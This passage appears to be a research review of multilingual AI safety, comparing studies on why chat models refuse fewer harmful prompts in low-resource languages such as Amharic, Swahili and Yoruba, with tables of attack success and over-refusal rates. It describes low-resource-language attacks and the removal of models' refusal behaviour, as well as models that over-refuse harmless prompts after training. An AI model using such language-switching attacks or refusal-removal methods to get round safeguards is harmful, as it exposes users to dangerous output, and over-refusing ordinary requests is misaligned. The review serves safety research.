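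With the 64 examples, the three models averaged 54.5. Two earlier steering methods, given the same data, scored 33.6 and 6.8, and the lower-scoring one refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement needed no data in the target language. High-resource data alone added 23.3 points in Qwen and 15.5 in Gemma, and the 64 target-language examples added about 4 more in each. Llama got worse with high-resource data alone, then gained 22.5 points from the examples. How much target-language data a developer needs may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

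Examples in one low-resource language also helped the classifier in others. A Gemma classifier calibrated on one of the six languages had an average F1 score of 0.912 on that language and 0.908 on the other five. (F1 combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best.) The examples can't have taught Gemma much Khmer or Sinhala, because examples in a different language worked nearly as well. They probably helped to set the threshold. Transfer was weaker in Llama, where F1 averaged 0.804 on the calibration language and 0.628 on the others.

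A few dozen examples may therefore do some of what developers usually hope to achieve with thousands. But the 64 examples were in addition to 4,000 prompts in high-resource languages, and they adjusted a small external classifier, not the model itself. Aziz and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning a model on 64 refusals in Khmer would work. Their method also needs access to the model's activations, which people who use a commercial model through its normal interface don't have.

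### Prompts the repair does not reach

Two of the models, Qwen and Llama, still did poorly in Amharic after the full repair. Qwen originally refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, a selectivity of −1.0. After the repair it refused 32.2% and 10.4%. Llama went from 9.8% and 7.0% to 32.3% and 8.4%. Selectivity rose by more than 20 points in both models, but they still failed to refuse about two-thirds of the harmful prompts. In Yoruba, the repaired Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful prompts but also 48.6% of harmless ones, which would make it close to useless for ordinary questions.

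Aziz and colleagues divided the remaining failures by cause. Either the classifier labelled a harmful prompt harmless, or it labelled the prompt correctly and the model still didn't refuse after the push. In Gemma, 93.7% of the failures were classifier errors, which a better threshold might fix. In Qwen, 67.8% were failures to refuse after the push. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between the two causes.

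Qwen's results in Amharic are the clearest example of the second kind. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged and still not refused. Calibrating the classifier better couldn't have helped with those. The push may have been too weak, since the researchers set λ from scores in high-resource languages, even though lower-resource languages had needed a stronger push. Qwen may also have attempted to refuse but been unable to write a coherent refusal in Amharic. The judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals unless they clearly refused.

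Human annotators checked 600 of the judge's labels in the low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had counted a refusal where the annotator saw none, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than the published ones.

### Whether the score measures harm or topic

The main weakness of this evidence is that the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, which contain blunt requests for help with things like hacking and weapons. Its harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as in harmfulness, so a model that recognised the Swahili word for "bomb" and little else could separate them quite well.

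*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed in English that classifiers trained on a model's activations can respond to the form of a prompt rather than its harmfulness. The researchers trained classifiers on several models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with datasets that included AdvBench and Alpaca. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a simple program that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B that had been 99.5% accurate on AdvBench got only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts right, labelling the rest harmful. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

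A better control would use matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt have the same topic and similar wording but ask for different things. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) applied this control to readouts fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, report the result for a direction computed, like that of Aziz and colleagues, from the difference between averages. In three model families, its AUC fell from at least 0.996 on prompts from the original sources to between 0.590 and 0.690 on matched pairs. A direction built from unmatched prompts may therefore measure mostly topic and wording, whatever the language.

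Balani and Panda ran a related test across languages, using Qwen2.5-7B and the multilingual model Aya Expanse 8B. They trained classifiers on activations from English prompts and applied them to nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard version used XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and contrasting harmful ones. The table shows AUC for six of the ten languages.

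| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy prompts, the results are similar to those of Aziz and colleagues. With hard prompts, the classifier does little better than guessing in Amharic and loses a good deal of accuracy in Swahili and Telugu, while its accuracy in Spanish hardly changes. The pretraining view would predict this pattern if the models picked up the general topic of a low-resource prompt but not the exact request.

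The study is limited, though, by its use of only 450 hard prompts, translated with a small version of NLLB. Many XSTest prompts depend on a single word with two meanings. If a translation turns the Python process into a snake, the prompt is no longer so clearly harmless. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the letters with the original, but one wrong word barely changes the score. Their best evidence against a translation problem is that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, yet AUC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

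They also found that the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for both tokens per word and translation quality. With only nine languages, the test couldn't separate these causes well. An English-trained classifier may also fail in Amharic because the model encodes the distinction between harmful and safe prompts differently there, rather than not at all. The paper describes XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe, which would leave no harmful prompts in the harmful group. Those prompts are actually unsafe and the numbers match, so this is probably an error in the write-up.

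Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from other datasets, including MultiJail, which human translators produced, and IndoSafety, which was adapted or written for Indonesia and its regional languages. The best Gemma classifier averaged 93.3% accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts on MultiJail and 90.2% on IndoSafety. But neither benchmark has matching harmless prompts, so they again used harmless ones from PolyRefuse. The classifiers also made more errors on prompts about privacy leaks and misleading information than on direct requests for malicious help. Aziz and colleagues note that the prompts with more errors contain fewer openly dangerous words. One would expect this pattern if the classifiers relied partly on vocabulary.

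The objection doesn't undo all of their findings. Removing the direction largely stopped refusals in high-resource languages, so it affects whether the models refuse, whatever it measures. A weaker version of that signal in Swahili could well explain why they refuse less there, even if the signal only indicates that a prompt is about weapons, not that it requests harm. Strengthening it might be enough for blunt requests. But the selectivity figures probably overstate how well the repaired models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the harmless prompts were so easy to recognise. Nobody has shown that the repaired models would still answer a question in Khmer about a forgotten password.

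### How well the models understood the languages

If the models understood almost nothing in the low-resource languages, the signal could hardly be more than word-spotting. Aziz and colleagues report scores that seem to suggest the models understood this little. The scores come from *Global MMLU* (2024), a translated multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. Before any repair, the scores in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba ranged from 26.2% to 28.0% for Qwen, 23.0% to 28.9% for Gemma, and 25.3% to 34.5% for Llama.

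It's hard to tell how much of this is weak comprehension without an English score from the same set-up. Gemma's 28.9% on the Swahili exam looks especially doubtful as a measure of comprehension, because the model refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts and only 1.0% of harmless ones. It also scored 46.0% in Swahili on a task from *IrokoBench* (2024), a benchmark for African languages. The task is to decide how two sentences relate, and guessing earns 33.3%. A poorly chosen prompt format can hide what a model knows. Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 33.3% on the *IrokoBench* task in English, a language it plainly understands.

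Qwen's weakness is more likely to be real. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), the newer Qwen3-8B scored 68.5% in English on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten choices per question, but 19.8% in Swahili and 12.8% in Yoruba. Comprehension in Aziz and colleagues' models therefore seems to range from reasonably good (Gemma in Swahili) to very poor (Qwen in Yoruba). The repair works across that range, but it is least selective where comprehension looks poorest. Aziz and colleagues used the exam scores to check whether the repair preserves general ability, but the scores are also weak evidence of that, because a model already near chance can hardly score lower.

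### Safety training where meaning is shared

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from a similar diagnosis but change the model itself. They argue that models represent meaning in a way largely shared between languages, while ordinary safety training ties refusals to the languages in the training data. Their method trains refusal on this shared representation, using safety data only in English, Chinese and Korean.

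To find the right layer, they ran the same questions through a model in several languages and measured how the activations clustered. For each activation, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and it approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart. Yang and colleagues calculated it once with the activations grouped by language and once with them grouped by question. They chose the layer where grouping by question won by the largest margin. It was the 14th of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and the 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In earlier and later layers, activations clustered mainly by language.

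Next, they froze the model and trained a small classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the activations at that layer. When the classifier flags a prompt, the method inserts a short note telling the model that the query is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language. Finally, they trained the model to respond with this note in its context, using a preference method that learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

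They tested ten languages and classed Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts in Swahili and Bengali that drew an unsafe response. The middle column shows the lowest percentage that any of six ordinary training methods reached with data in the same three training languages.

| Test and model | Language | Original model | Best ordinary method | LASA |
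|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail, Llama | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 |
| MultiJail, Llama | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 |
| MultiJail, Qwen | Swahili | 56 | 44 | 13 |
| MultiJail, Qwen | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 5 |
| HarmBench, Llama | Swahili | 58 | 23 | 16 |
| HarmBench, Llama | Bengali | 65 | 15 | 17 |
| HarmBench, Qwen | Swahili | 86 | 56 | 25 |
| HarmBench, Qwen | Bengali | 52 | 14 | 16 |

LASA's advantage is largest in Swahili, especially in Qwen. In Bengali, the best ordinary methods did slightly better than LASA on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that the researchers had translated. The ordinary methods sharply reduced unsafe responses in Bengali without any Bengali safety data, so some safety training carries over between languages without a special method.

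With the classifier at the chosen layer, Llama gave unsafe responses to an average of 2.8% of prompts across the ten languages, compared with 8.0% when the classifier was at the last layer, which was worse than the best ordinary method (4.4%). Replacing the preference method with either of two others changed the averages by little more than a percentage point, although Qwen's rate in Swahili ranged from 15.5% to 28.5%.

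These results are stronger than those of Aziz and colleagues in one respect, because the model received no examples in the target language, not even for calibration. But both safety tests contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal. Yang and colleagues found that general ability held up on translated exams, mathematics problems and conversation tests. The classifier's safety data and general data came from separate collections, so it may also have learned differences in topic and style. GPT-4o, which judged the responses, agreed with human labels only 80% of the time in Swahili, compared with at least 95% in the other nine languages.

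Yang and colleagues also found a limit to their own approach. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier recognised harm in Swahili more accurately in models that did better on a Swahili version of MMLU. They fitted the relationship with the curve

safety accuracy = c (1 − a e^(−b × MMLU accuracy))

where a, b and c are constants. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. It fits closely, but it has three adjustable constants, and the paper lists only six Qwen2.5 models. Larger models also tend to be better at everything, so better Swahili may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern suggests that a model needs a fair grasp of a language before it can recognise harm in it, and that further gains in comprehension then add less. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.3% and 44.3% on MMLU across Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, well above guessing. LASA's main results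 therefore come from languages that the models partly understood, not from ones like Kamba that they may hardly have seen.

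## The view that better safety data works

Unlike the first two explanations, which place the fault in the model, the third places it in the data. On this view, the Llama 2 model that Shen and colleagues trained hardly improved in Kamba because its machine-translated examples were poor.

Several groups have since tried better data, or better ways of using it, and most report large gains. Attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, often falls to a few percent, sometimes even in languages that weren't in the training data. It is less clear whether the models barely understood some of these languages, or understood them all fairly well but had little safety training in them.

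### How bad translation can look like bad comprehension

Safety training in low-resource languages usually relies on machine-translated examples, and machine translation tends to be worst in the languages that chat models understand least. When the training fails, either the poor translations or the model's poor understanding of the language could be the cause.

A bad translation can spoil a training example in several ways. If an English prompt asks how to cook methamphetamine but the Igbo version only asks how to cook, pairing it with a refusal teaches the model to refuse a harmless question. If the refusal is garbled in translation, the model learns to write garbled Igbo. In a preference pair, the better reply may be only slightly better, and a rough translation can hide the difference the model was supposed to learn.

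The u × r model shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Let q be the share of training examples that keep their meaning in translation, and suppose the model learns only from examples that it understands and that still make sense. Training then raises r, the chance that it refuses a harmful prompt it has understood, by 0.4 × u × q. That increase is about 0.11 whether u is 0.3 and q is 0.9 or the other way round. The language with low u needs more pretraining text and the one with low q needs a better translator, but the harmful rate would look much the same in both because it leaves out irrelevant replies. Nobody knows what q was in the Llama 2 experiment.

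Translation could also partly explain why the reward model in that experiment scored at chance (50%) in the low-resource languages, since the comparisons that tested it were translated too. It probably isn't the whole explanation. In the high-resource languages, the reward model was right 63.3% of the time. If translation had erased the difference between the two replies in half of the comparisons, the model would have scored at chance on those and about 56.7% overall. For the overall score to fall to 50%, translation would have had to erase the difference in nearly every comparison. Errors in the reward model's training data could account for some of the remaining gap.

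Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, criticise the Llama 2 experiment for using machine-translated data. They instead used text that people wrote in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore, taken from a local web forum and Singapore-based sections of Reddit. They put each text into conversational prompts, had GPT-4o write refusals for the unsafe ones, and fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 9.3% to 98.5%, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 0.2% to 1.2%.

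In their later runs, how often the model refused safe prompts depended heavily on what the training data contained. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers trained it further with KTO, a preference method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The model refused 1.0% of safe prompts when the data included both safe and unsafe prompts, and 30.6% when it included only unsafe ones. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs of responses and so could use only the unsafe prompts. When they applied it without fine-tuning first, the model refused 69.4% of safe prompts. The quality of the Singlish was the same in all these runs.

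The abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the share of unsafe prompts with a toxic response fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. Since the final model refused 99.6% of those prompts, nearly all of the remaining "toxic" responses must have been refusals. The toxicity detector may have reacted to words that the refusals repeated from the prompts.

This is a clear success for natural data, but Singlish is very different from Kamba. Most Singlish vocabulary is English, and Lim and colleagues chose a model whose training text suited Singlish. The model had little safety training for Singlish, which is a different problem from being unable to read it. The researchers also didn't train a second model on machine-translated examples, so the experiment can't show how much the natural text contributed.

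### Taking the harm out before translating

Natural text of this kind is scarce in most low-resource languages, so Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, try to improve translated data. Because a model with good safety training is likely to refuse to translate a harmful prompt, they remove the harmful words, translate the rest, and then put harmful words back in. The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, has more than a million prompts for training and testing.

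Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, finds the words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with a labelled slot, so "How do I build a bomb in my kitchen?" becomes something like "How do I build EXPLOSIVE in my kitchen?" A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense. Gemma translates the sentence around the slot, and GPT-OSS checks the language, translation quality and slot position. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, then fills each of the three templates with up to five sets of harmful terms in the target language, so one English prompt can yield 15 harmful prompts in Yoruba.

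The same templates also take harmless terms, such as "a spice rack" in place of the bomb. Each harmful template therefore has a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording, a much closer match than the unrelated everyday instructions that Aziz and colleagues used. In a third version, Gemma inserts local groups, institutions and events from a list it has drawn up for each language. A Nigerian user is more likely to ask about a Nigerian extremist group than about the American one in an English dataset.

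Experts who were native or fluent speakers of 11 languages rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened prompt still seemed harmful, so some of the over-refusal figures below are probably too high. Only one or two people rated each language, so the study is weak evidence of whether the Amharic prompts are as good as the French ones.

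For training, the researchers expanded 2,000 English prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, into 44 languages. Gemma wrote refusals for the harmful versions and answers for the harmless ones. General instruction data made up about three-quarters of the mixture. The researchers also added 25,103 short harmless requests, because almost all the short requests in the rest of the safety data were paired with refusals.

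They fine-tuned several models on this mixture, including Apertus, a Swiss model built for multilingual use, and Olmo, which the Allen Institute for AI built mainly on English text. They then used direct preference optimisation on pairs drawn from each model's own answers. Of Apertus's 58,272 pairs, 53,184 concerned harmless prompts, so this stage mostly taught it not to refuse harmless requests. The table gives results, averaged across languages other than English, on HarmBench prompts, which the researchers kept out of training.

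| Model | Attack success, as released | After fine-tuning | After both stages | Over-refusal, as released | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Apertus improved on both attack success and over-refusal. Llama became much safer with a small increase in over-refusal, but its score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. Olmo's improvement is less convincing, because it refused about one harmless prompt in five. When the researchers started from the Apertus base model, which had no earlier safety training, they got 1.5% attack success and 7.7% over-refusal, almost the same as with the released version.

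These averages include many well-resourced languages, such as German and Japanese. The next table covers five African languages and Nepali. The training data included Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba but not Hausa, Zulu or Nepali. Each cell gives the percentage for the model as released and after both stages of training.

| Language | Apertus, attack success | Apertus, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal | Olmo, attack success | Olmo, over-refusal |
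|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 31.8 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 4.5 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
| Swahili | 13.9 → 1.4 | 7.1 → 10.5 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 45.1 |
| Yoruba | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 0.0 → 14.7 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 0.6 → 9.7 |
| Hausa | 11.1 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 10.4 → 7.7 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 1.2 → 13.7 |
| Zulu | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 0.3 → 10.1 |
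| Nepali | 6.3 → 1.9 | 11.5 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 3.5 | 0.5 → 8.0 | 23.1 → 7.5 | 1.5 → 7.6 |

The best result was for Apertus in Amharic, where unsafe answers fell from nearly a third of harmful prompts to about one in 75, and the model still refused few harmless ones. In Yoruba, Apertus improved as much on harmful prompts but began refusing more than a quarter of harmless ones. Olmo did worse still in Swahili. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell by about 19 percentage points, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by about 45, so it may have learned to refuse Swahili prompts in general more than to recognise harmful ones.

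Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training, the only increase among 177 combinations of model and language. The starting rate was probably low because Olmo could seldom write a usable answer in Amharic, rather than because it was unusually safe in that language, since it did worse in French, at 8.5%. Training then probably made it better at answering without making it refuse. The pretraining view predicts this kind of result for a model that knows very little of a language.

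The evaluation included 16 languages that were absent from the training data. On average, safety improved almost as much in these languages as in the others. The success rate of attacks on Apertus fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in the absent languages and from 10.2% to 1.1% in the languages it had trained on. For Llama, the rate fell from 16.0% to about 2% in both groups. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned a way of refusing that carries over between languages.

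Most of the 16 are European, though, and several have a close relative in the training data. Catalan has Spanish, and Bosnian has Croatian and Serbian. Hausa and Zulu have no close relative there, and in Apertus they ended at 6.9% and 9.7%. Without these two, the average for the absent languages would be 1.4%. Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, which did have training examples, all ended at 1.4% or lower, even though they had started higher than Hausa and Zulu. This is the best evidence in these trials that examples in the low-resource language itself make a difference. But it comes from only five languages and one model, and the contrast is weaker in Llama.

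Local terms also matter because they expose different failures. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the terms, local terms made Apertus and a larger Olmo model fail about as often as generic ones, but often on different requests. Fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that succeeded did so with both sets of terms, and about 45% of the failures that occurred with only one set occurred with the local one. Even well-translated English data would miss some of these local-only failures.

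The training runs don't show which part of the method helped, because every model got the same safety data, which combined templates, local terms and harmless counterparts. The results show that large amounts of carefully filtered synthetic data can work in Amharic or Swahili, but no model was trained on an ordinary translation of the same prompts, which might have worked too.

The scores also come from an automated judge, and two other judges agreed with it only moderately about which answers were unsafe, less so in low-resource languages than in English. All three judges rated the models safer after training, so the direction of the result looks sound, but the per-language figures are less precise than they appear. Many of the averages include at least one language in which the researchers could score fewer than 30 replies, and some of the zeros for over-refusal may reflect very small samples.

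### Which languages the data should come from

If refusals carry over between languages, a developer might do better to buy more English examples than examples in the target language. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this with RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. They had models write the harmful prompts directly in each language instead of translating a single English set. Each prompt comes with a refusal, marked as better, and a harmful answer, marked as worse.

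They started from two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. The removal method is similar to the one Aziz and colleagues used to remove the harmfulness direction, except that it can change the model permanently. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation with four mixtures of data. Because the starting models hardly refuse, it is easier to see what each mixture contributes. The table shows average attack success in six languages they call high-resource, such as English and Spanish, and six they call low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

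| Training data | Examples | 8B, high | 8B, low | 70B, high | 70B, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mixture of all 12 languages gave the lowest attack success in both models. Their figures show this only for the larger model. In the smaller one, the balanced mixture had the highest overall average of the four mixtures, 3.5%, and the mixture without English had the lowest, 2.1%.

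The language of the replies may explain part of the difference. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the prompt, so it had to refuse Slovenian requests in Slovenian. Training on examples of this helped a lot. Attacks in Slovenian succeeded 19.8% of the time after English-only training and 1.5% of the time after balanced training. The smaller model often switched languages. After English-only training, the share of its replies in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it was refusing these users in English, it didn't need to have learned to refuse in their languages. Such refusals would count as safe but would be of little use to someone who can't read English.

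The mixtures also differ in size, so the 70B model may have gained partly from having 12 times as many examples. Another set of runs gives a better-controlled comparison, training the 8B model on one language at a time with the same number of examples in each. English data produced lower attack success than a language's own data in Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian, while own-language data did better in Czech and Slovenian. All six differences were about two points or less, so the choice between English and own-language data hardly mattered for this model.

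Llama has more than a bare understanding of all these languages. The released 8B model scored 50.2% in Polish, 50.9% in Czech and 42.1% in Lithuanian on *Global MMLU*, compared with 65.9% in English and 25% for guessing. Yet it gave unsafe answers to 34.6% of harmful prompts in Latvian and 33.7% in Slovenian, against 0.6% in English. This is good evidence that a model can follow a language well enough and still be unsafe in it because it lacks safety training, but it isn't evidence about Kamba.

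There is also reason to distrust some of the very low attack success rates. RefusEU contains no harmless prompts, and Lim and colleagues found that preference training on harmful prompts alone made their model refuse most things. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU and found a 0.0% attack success rate on the MultiJail prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which is in the dataset. Refusals learned in European languages may transfer very well to these languages, or the model may refuse almost everything. The result fits both explanations because MultiJail has no harmless prompts either.

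Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, come closer to testing languages that models know poorly. They translated English harmful prompts and safe responses into other languages, including Bengali and Swahili, and trained only the parts of a model that seemed responsible for refusals. To find these parts, they looked for units that contribute to refusing harmful prompts but not to answering harmless ones. They then linked pairs of units in neighbouring layers that tended to be active together, or where changing one changed the other. On one test, switching off the linked units raised the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 31.4% to 60.3%, compared with 34.3% when the same number of units were switched off at random.

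Some of these links appeared in both English and other languages, and the researchers suggest that refusals learned in English reach the other languages through them. They fine-tuned less than 1% of the weights, all connected with the English links, and compared this with other ways of training. The table shows average attack success on MultiJail.

| Weights trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
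|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| All weights | 8.7 | 24.5 | 8.9 |
| LoRA (a small extra set) | 2.5 | 24.9 | 5.9 |
| Refusal links only | 2.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Targeted fine-tuning helped Qwen a great deal, while ordinary fine-tuning had little effect. A developer who saw only the ordinary result might have concluded that the data was useless or that Qwen couldn't read the prompts. The choice of method made much less difference in Llama. Translated data also worked better here than critics of the Llama 2 experiment might expect. With the targeted method, the success rate of Swahili attacks on Llama fell from 37.8% to 5.7% on MultiJail, and from 48.6% to 1.4% on AdvBench-x, a translated version of the AdvBench prompts.

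To find out whether the target language has to be in the data, Miao and colleagues retrained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and then testing on it. Average attack success on MultiJail still fell, from 10.1% to 3.9%. For Bengali it was 7.3% without Bengali examples and 4.1% in the main experiment, which included them. For Korean the figures were 1.9% and 1.6%. The target-language examples apparently helped more in Bengali, which has less text than Korean. The comparison is rough, because the paper gives two starting values for Gemma in Bengali, 13.0% and 20.3%. The researchers never left out Swahili. The training data also always included several languages besides English, so the experiment doesn't show what high-resource data could do alone.

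Miao and colleagues take their results as evidence that models understand harmful prompts in these languages but fail to act on that understanding. They cite a model that complied with a harmful request in one language but also answered a general-knowledge question correctly in that language. One correct answer is weak evidence of comprehension. Still, their experiments show that the data-quality view and the recognition view can be hard to tell apart, because even mediocre data may be enough if a model already recognises harm, provided that training changes the right weights.

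### Doing without responses in the target language

Good responses are the hardest part of safety data to produce. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that fine-tuning needs a safe response to every prompt in every language, and that preference methods need a worse response as well. It proposes a method that needs neither in the target language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the need for responses in low-resource languages. It keeps ordinary safety training in one language and adds a second training objective that uses translations of the prompts.

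The added objective makes a model's internal representations of the same prompt in different languages more nearly collinear, meaning that they point in the same direction. For two activations a and b, one can measure this with

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which equals 1 when they point exactly the same way, whatever their lengths. If a Swahili prompt points the same way as its English translation, whatever the model has learned to do with the English prompt should carry over. Bu and colleagues report better generalisation across languages and tasks.

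The method needs no Swahili refusals, but it does need prompts translated between English and Swahili. Each pair also trains the model to treat the two sentences as having the same meaning, which might improve its comprehension of Swahili as well as its refusals. Translation quality also becomes a problem again, since a mistranslated prompt would teach the model the wrong meaning for the Swahili sentence.

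*MPO* (2025) transfers a different quantity, the reward gap, which is how strongly the model favours a safe response over an unsafe one. It measures the gap in the model's dominant language and trains the model to match it in other languages. Two later tests of the method on Llama 3.1 8B gave conflicting results. Miao and colleagues found that the method cut attack success on MultiJail from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali. Neuwinger and colleagues, using a public version of the trained model, found a slight rise, from 4.3% to 5.1% on average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

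The difference in starting figures is more worrying than the disagreement. Both groups tested the same released model on the same set of prompts, but one found roughly ten times as many unsafe answers as the other. They used different judges, and Neuwinger and colleagues warn that their figures aren't comparable with other published results on MultiJail. A 30-point improvement in one paper could therefore be larger than the total rate of unsafe answers measured in another. It is reasonably safe to compare methods within a paper, but not between papers.

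### Better data or better models

The models in these trials, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Apertus, are also all better at languages other than English than the Llama 2 model in the other experiment. When safety data works in Swahili in 2026, it may be partly because of the Swahili in the pretraining text. The same applies to the Aya model, whose safety distillation worked after pretraining, but on a base model with unusually broad language coverage.

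The closest thing to a test in a barely understood language is Llama 3.1 8B in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues found that the model scored at or not far above chance on a translated exam in four low-resource languages, including Amharic. With MSafeTemp, the success rate of attacks on the model in Amharic still fell from 15.3% to 3.6%, and the model refused only 4.5% of harmless prompts with similar wording. If the exam scores are a fair guide to comprehension, added safety data helped in a language the model could hardly read.

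That conclusion needs some care. A low attack success rate doesn't mean that the model refused, since nonsensical replies don't count as unsafe either. The harmful and harmless prompts also differ mainly in the words that fill the slots. This is a harder test than comparing bomb-making with everyday instructions, but a model could still pass it by knowing the Amharic for "bomb", "heroin" and a few hundred other dangerous words. That vocabulary would help with blunt requests, but not with a question about getting into an email account, where the harm depends on whose account it is.

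A direct test would keep the model fixed and vary only the quality of the data. Researchers could have fluent speakers and a translation model each translate the same safety examples into a language such as Kamba, train one copy of the model on each set, and compare how well the two copies distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the languages in the data, Miao and colleagues varied which weights they trained, and Neuwinger and colleagues gave the same safety data to different models. None of them compared good and bad versions of the same examples in a language the model barely understood.

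## Whether harm is represented in languages the model barely knows

If harmful and harmless prompts in Twi produce indistinguishable activations in a model, safety training has no representation of harm to build on, and the developer has to improve the model's Twi first. If the activations differ slightly, a small amount of safety data may be enough, as the 64-example repair by Aziz and colleagues suggests.

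Researchers seem to disagree about whether a model's representation of harm survives in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found that it does, but *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Abigail Oppong, P Sam Sahil and colleagues, concludes that very little of it does. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in languages that included Swahili and Amharic.

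### The English refusal signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues started from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. They translated the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate, and native speakers on the research team corrected the results. The same speakers then rewrote each question as people in their communities might ask it, keeping the harmful intent. Some of the rewrites were slight. In one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changed.

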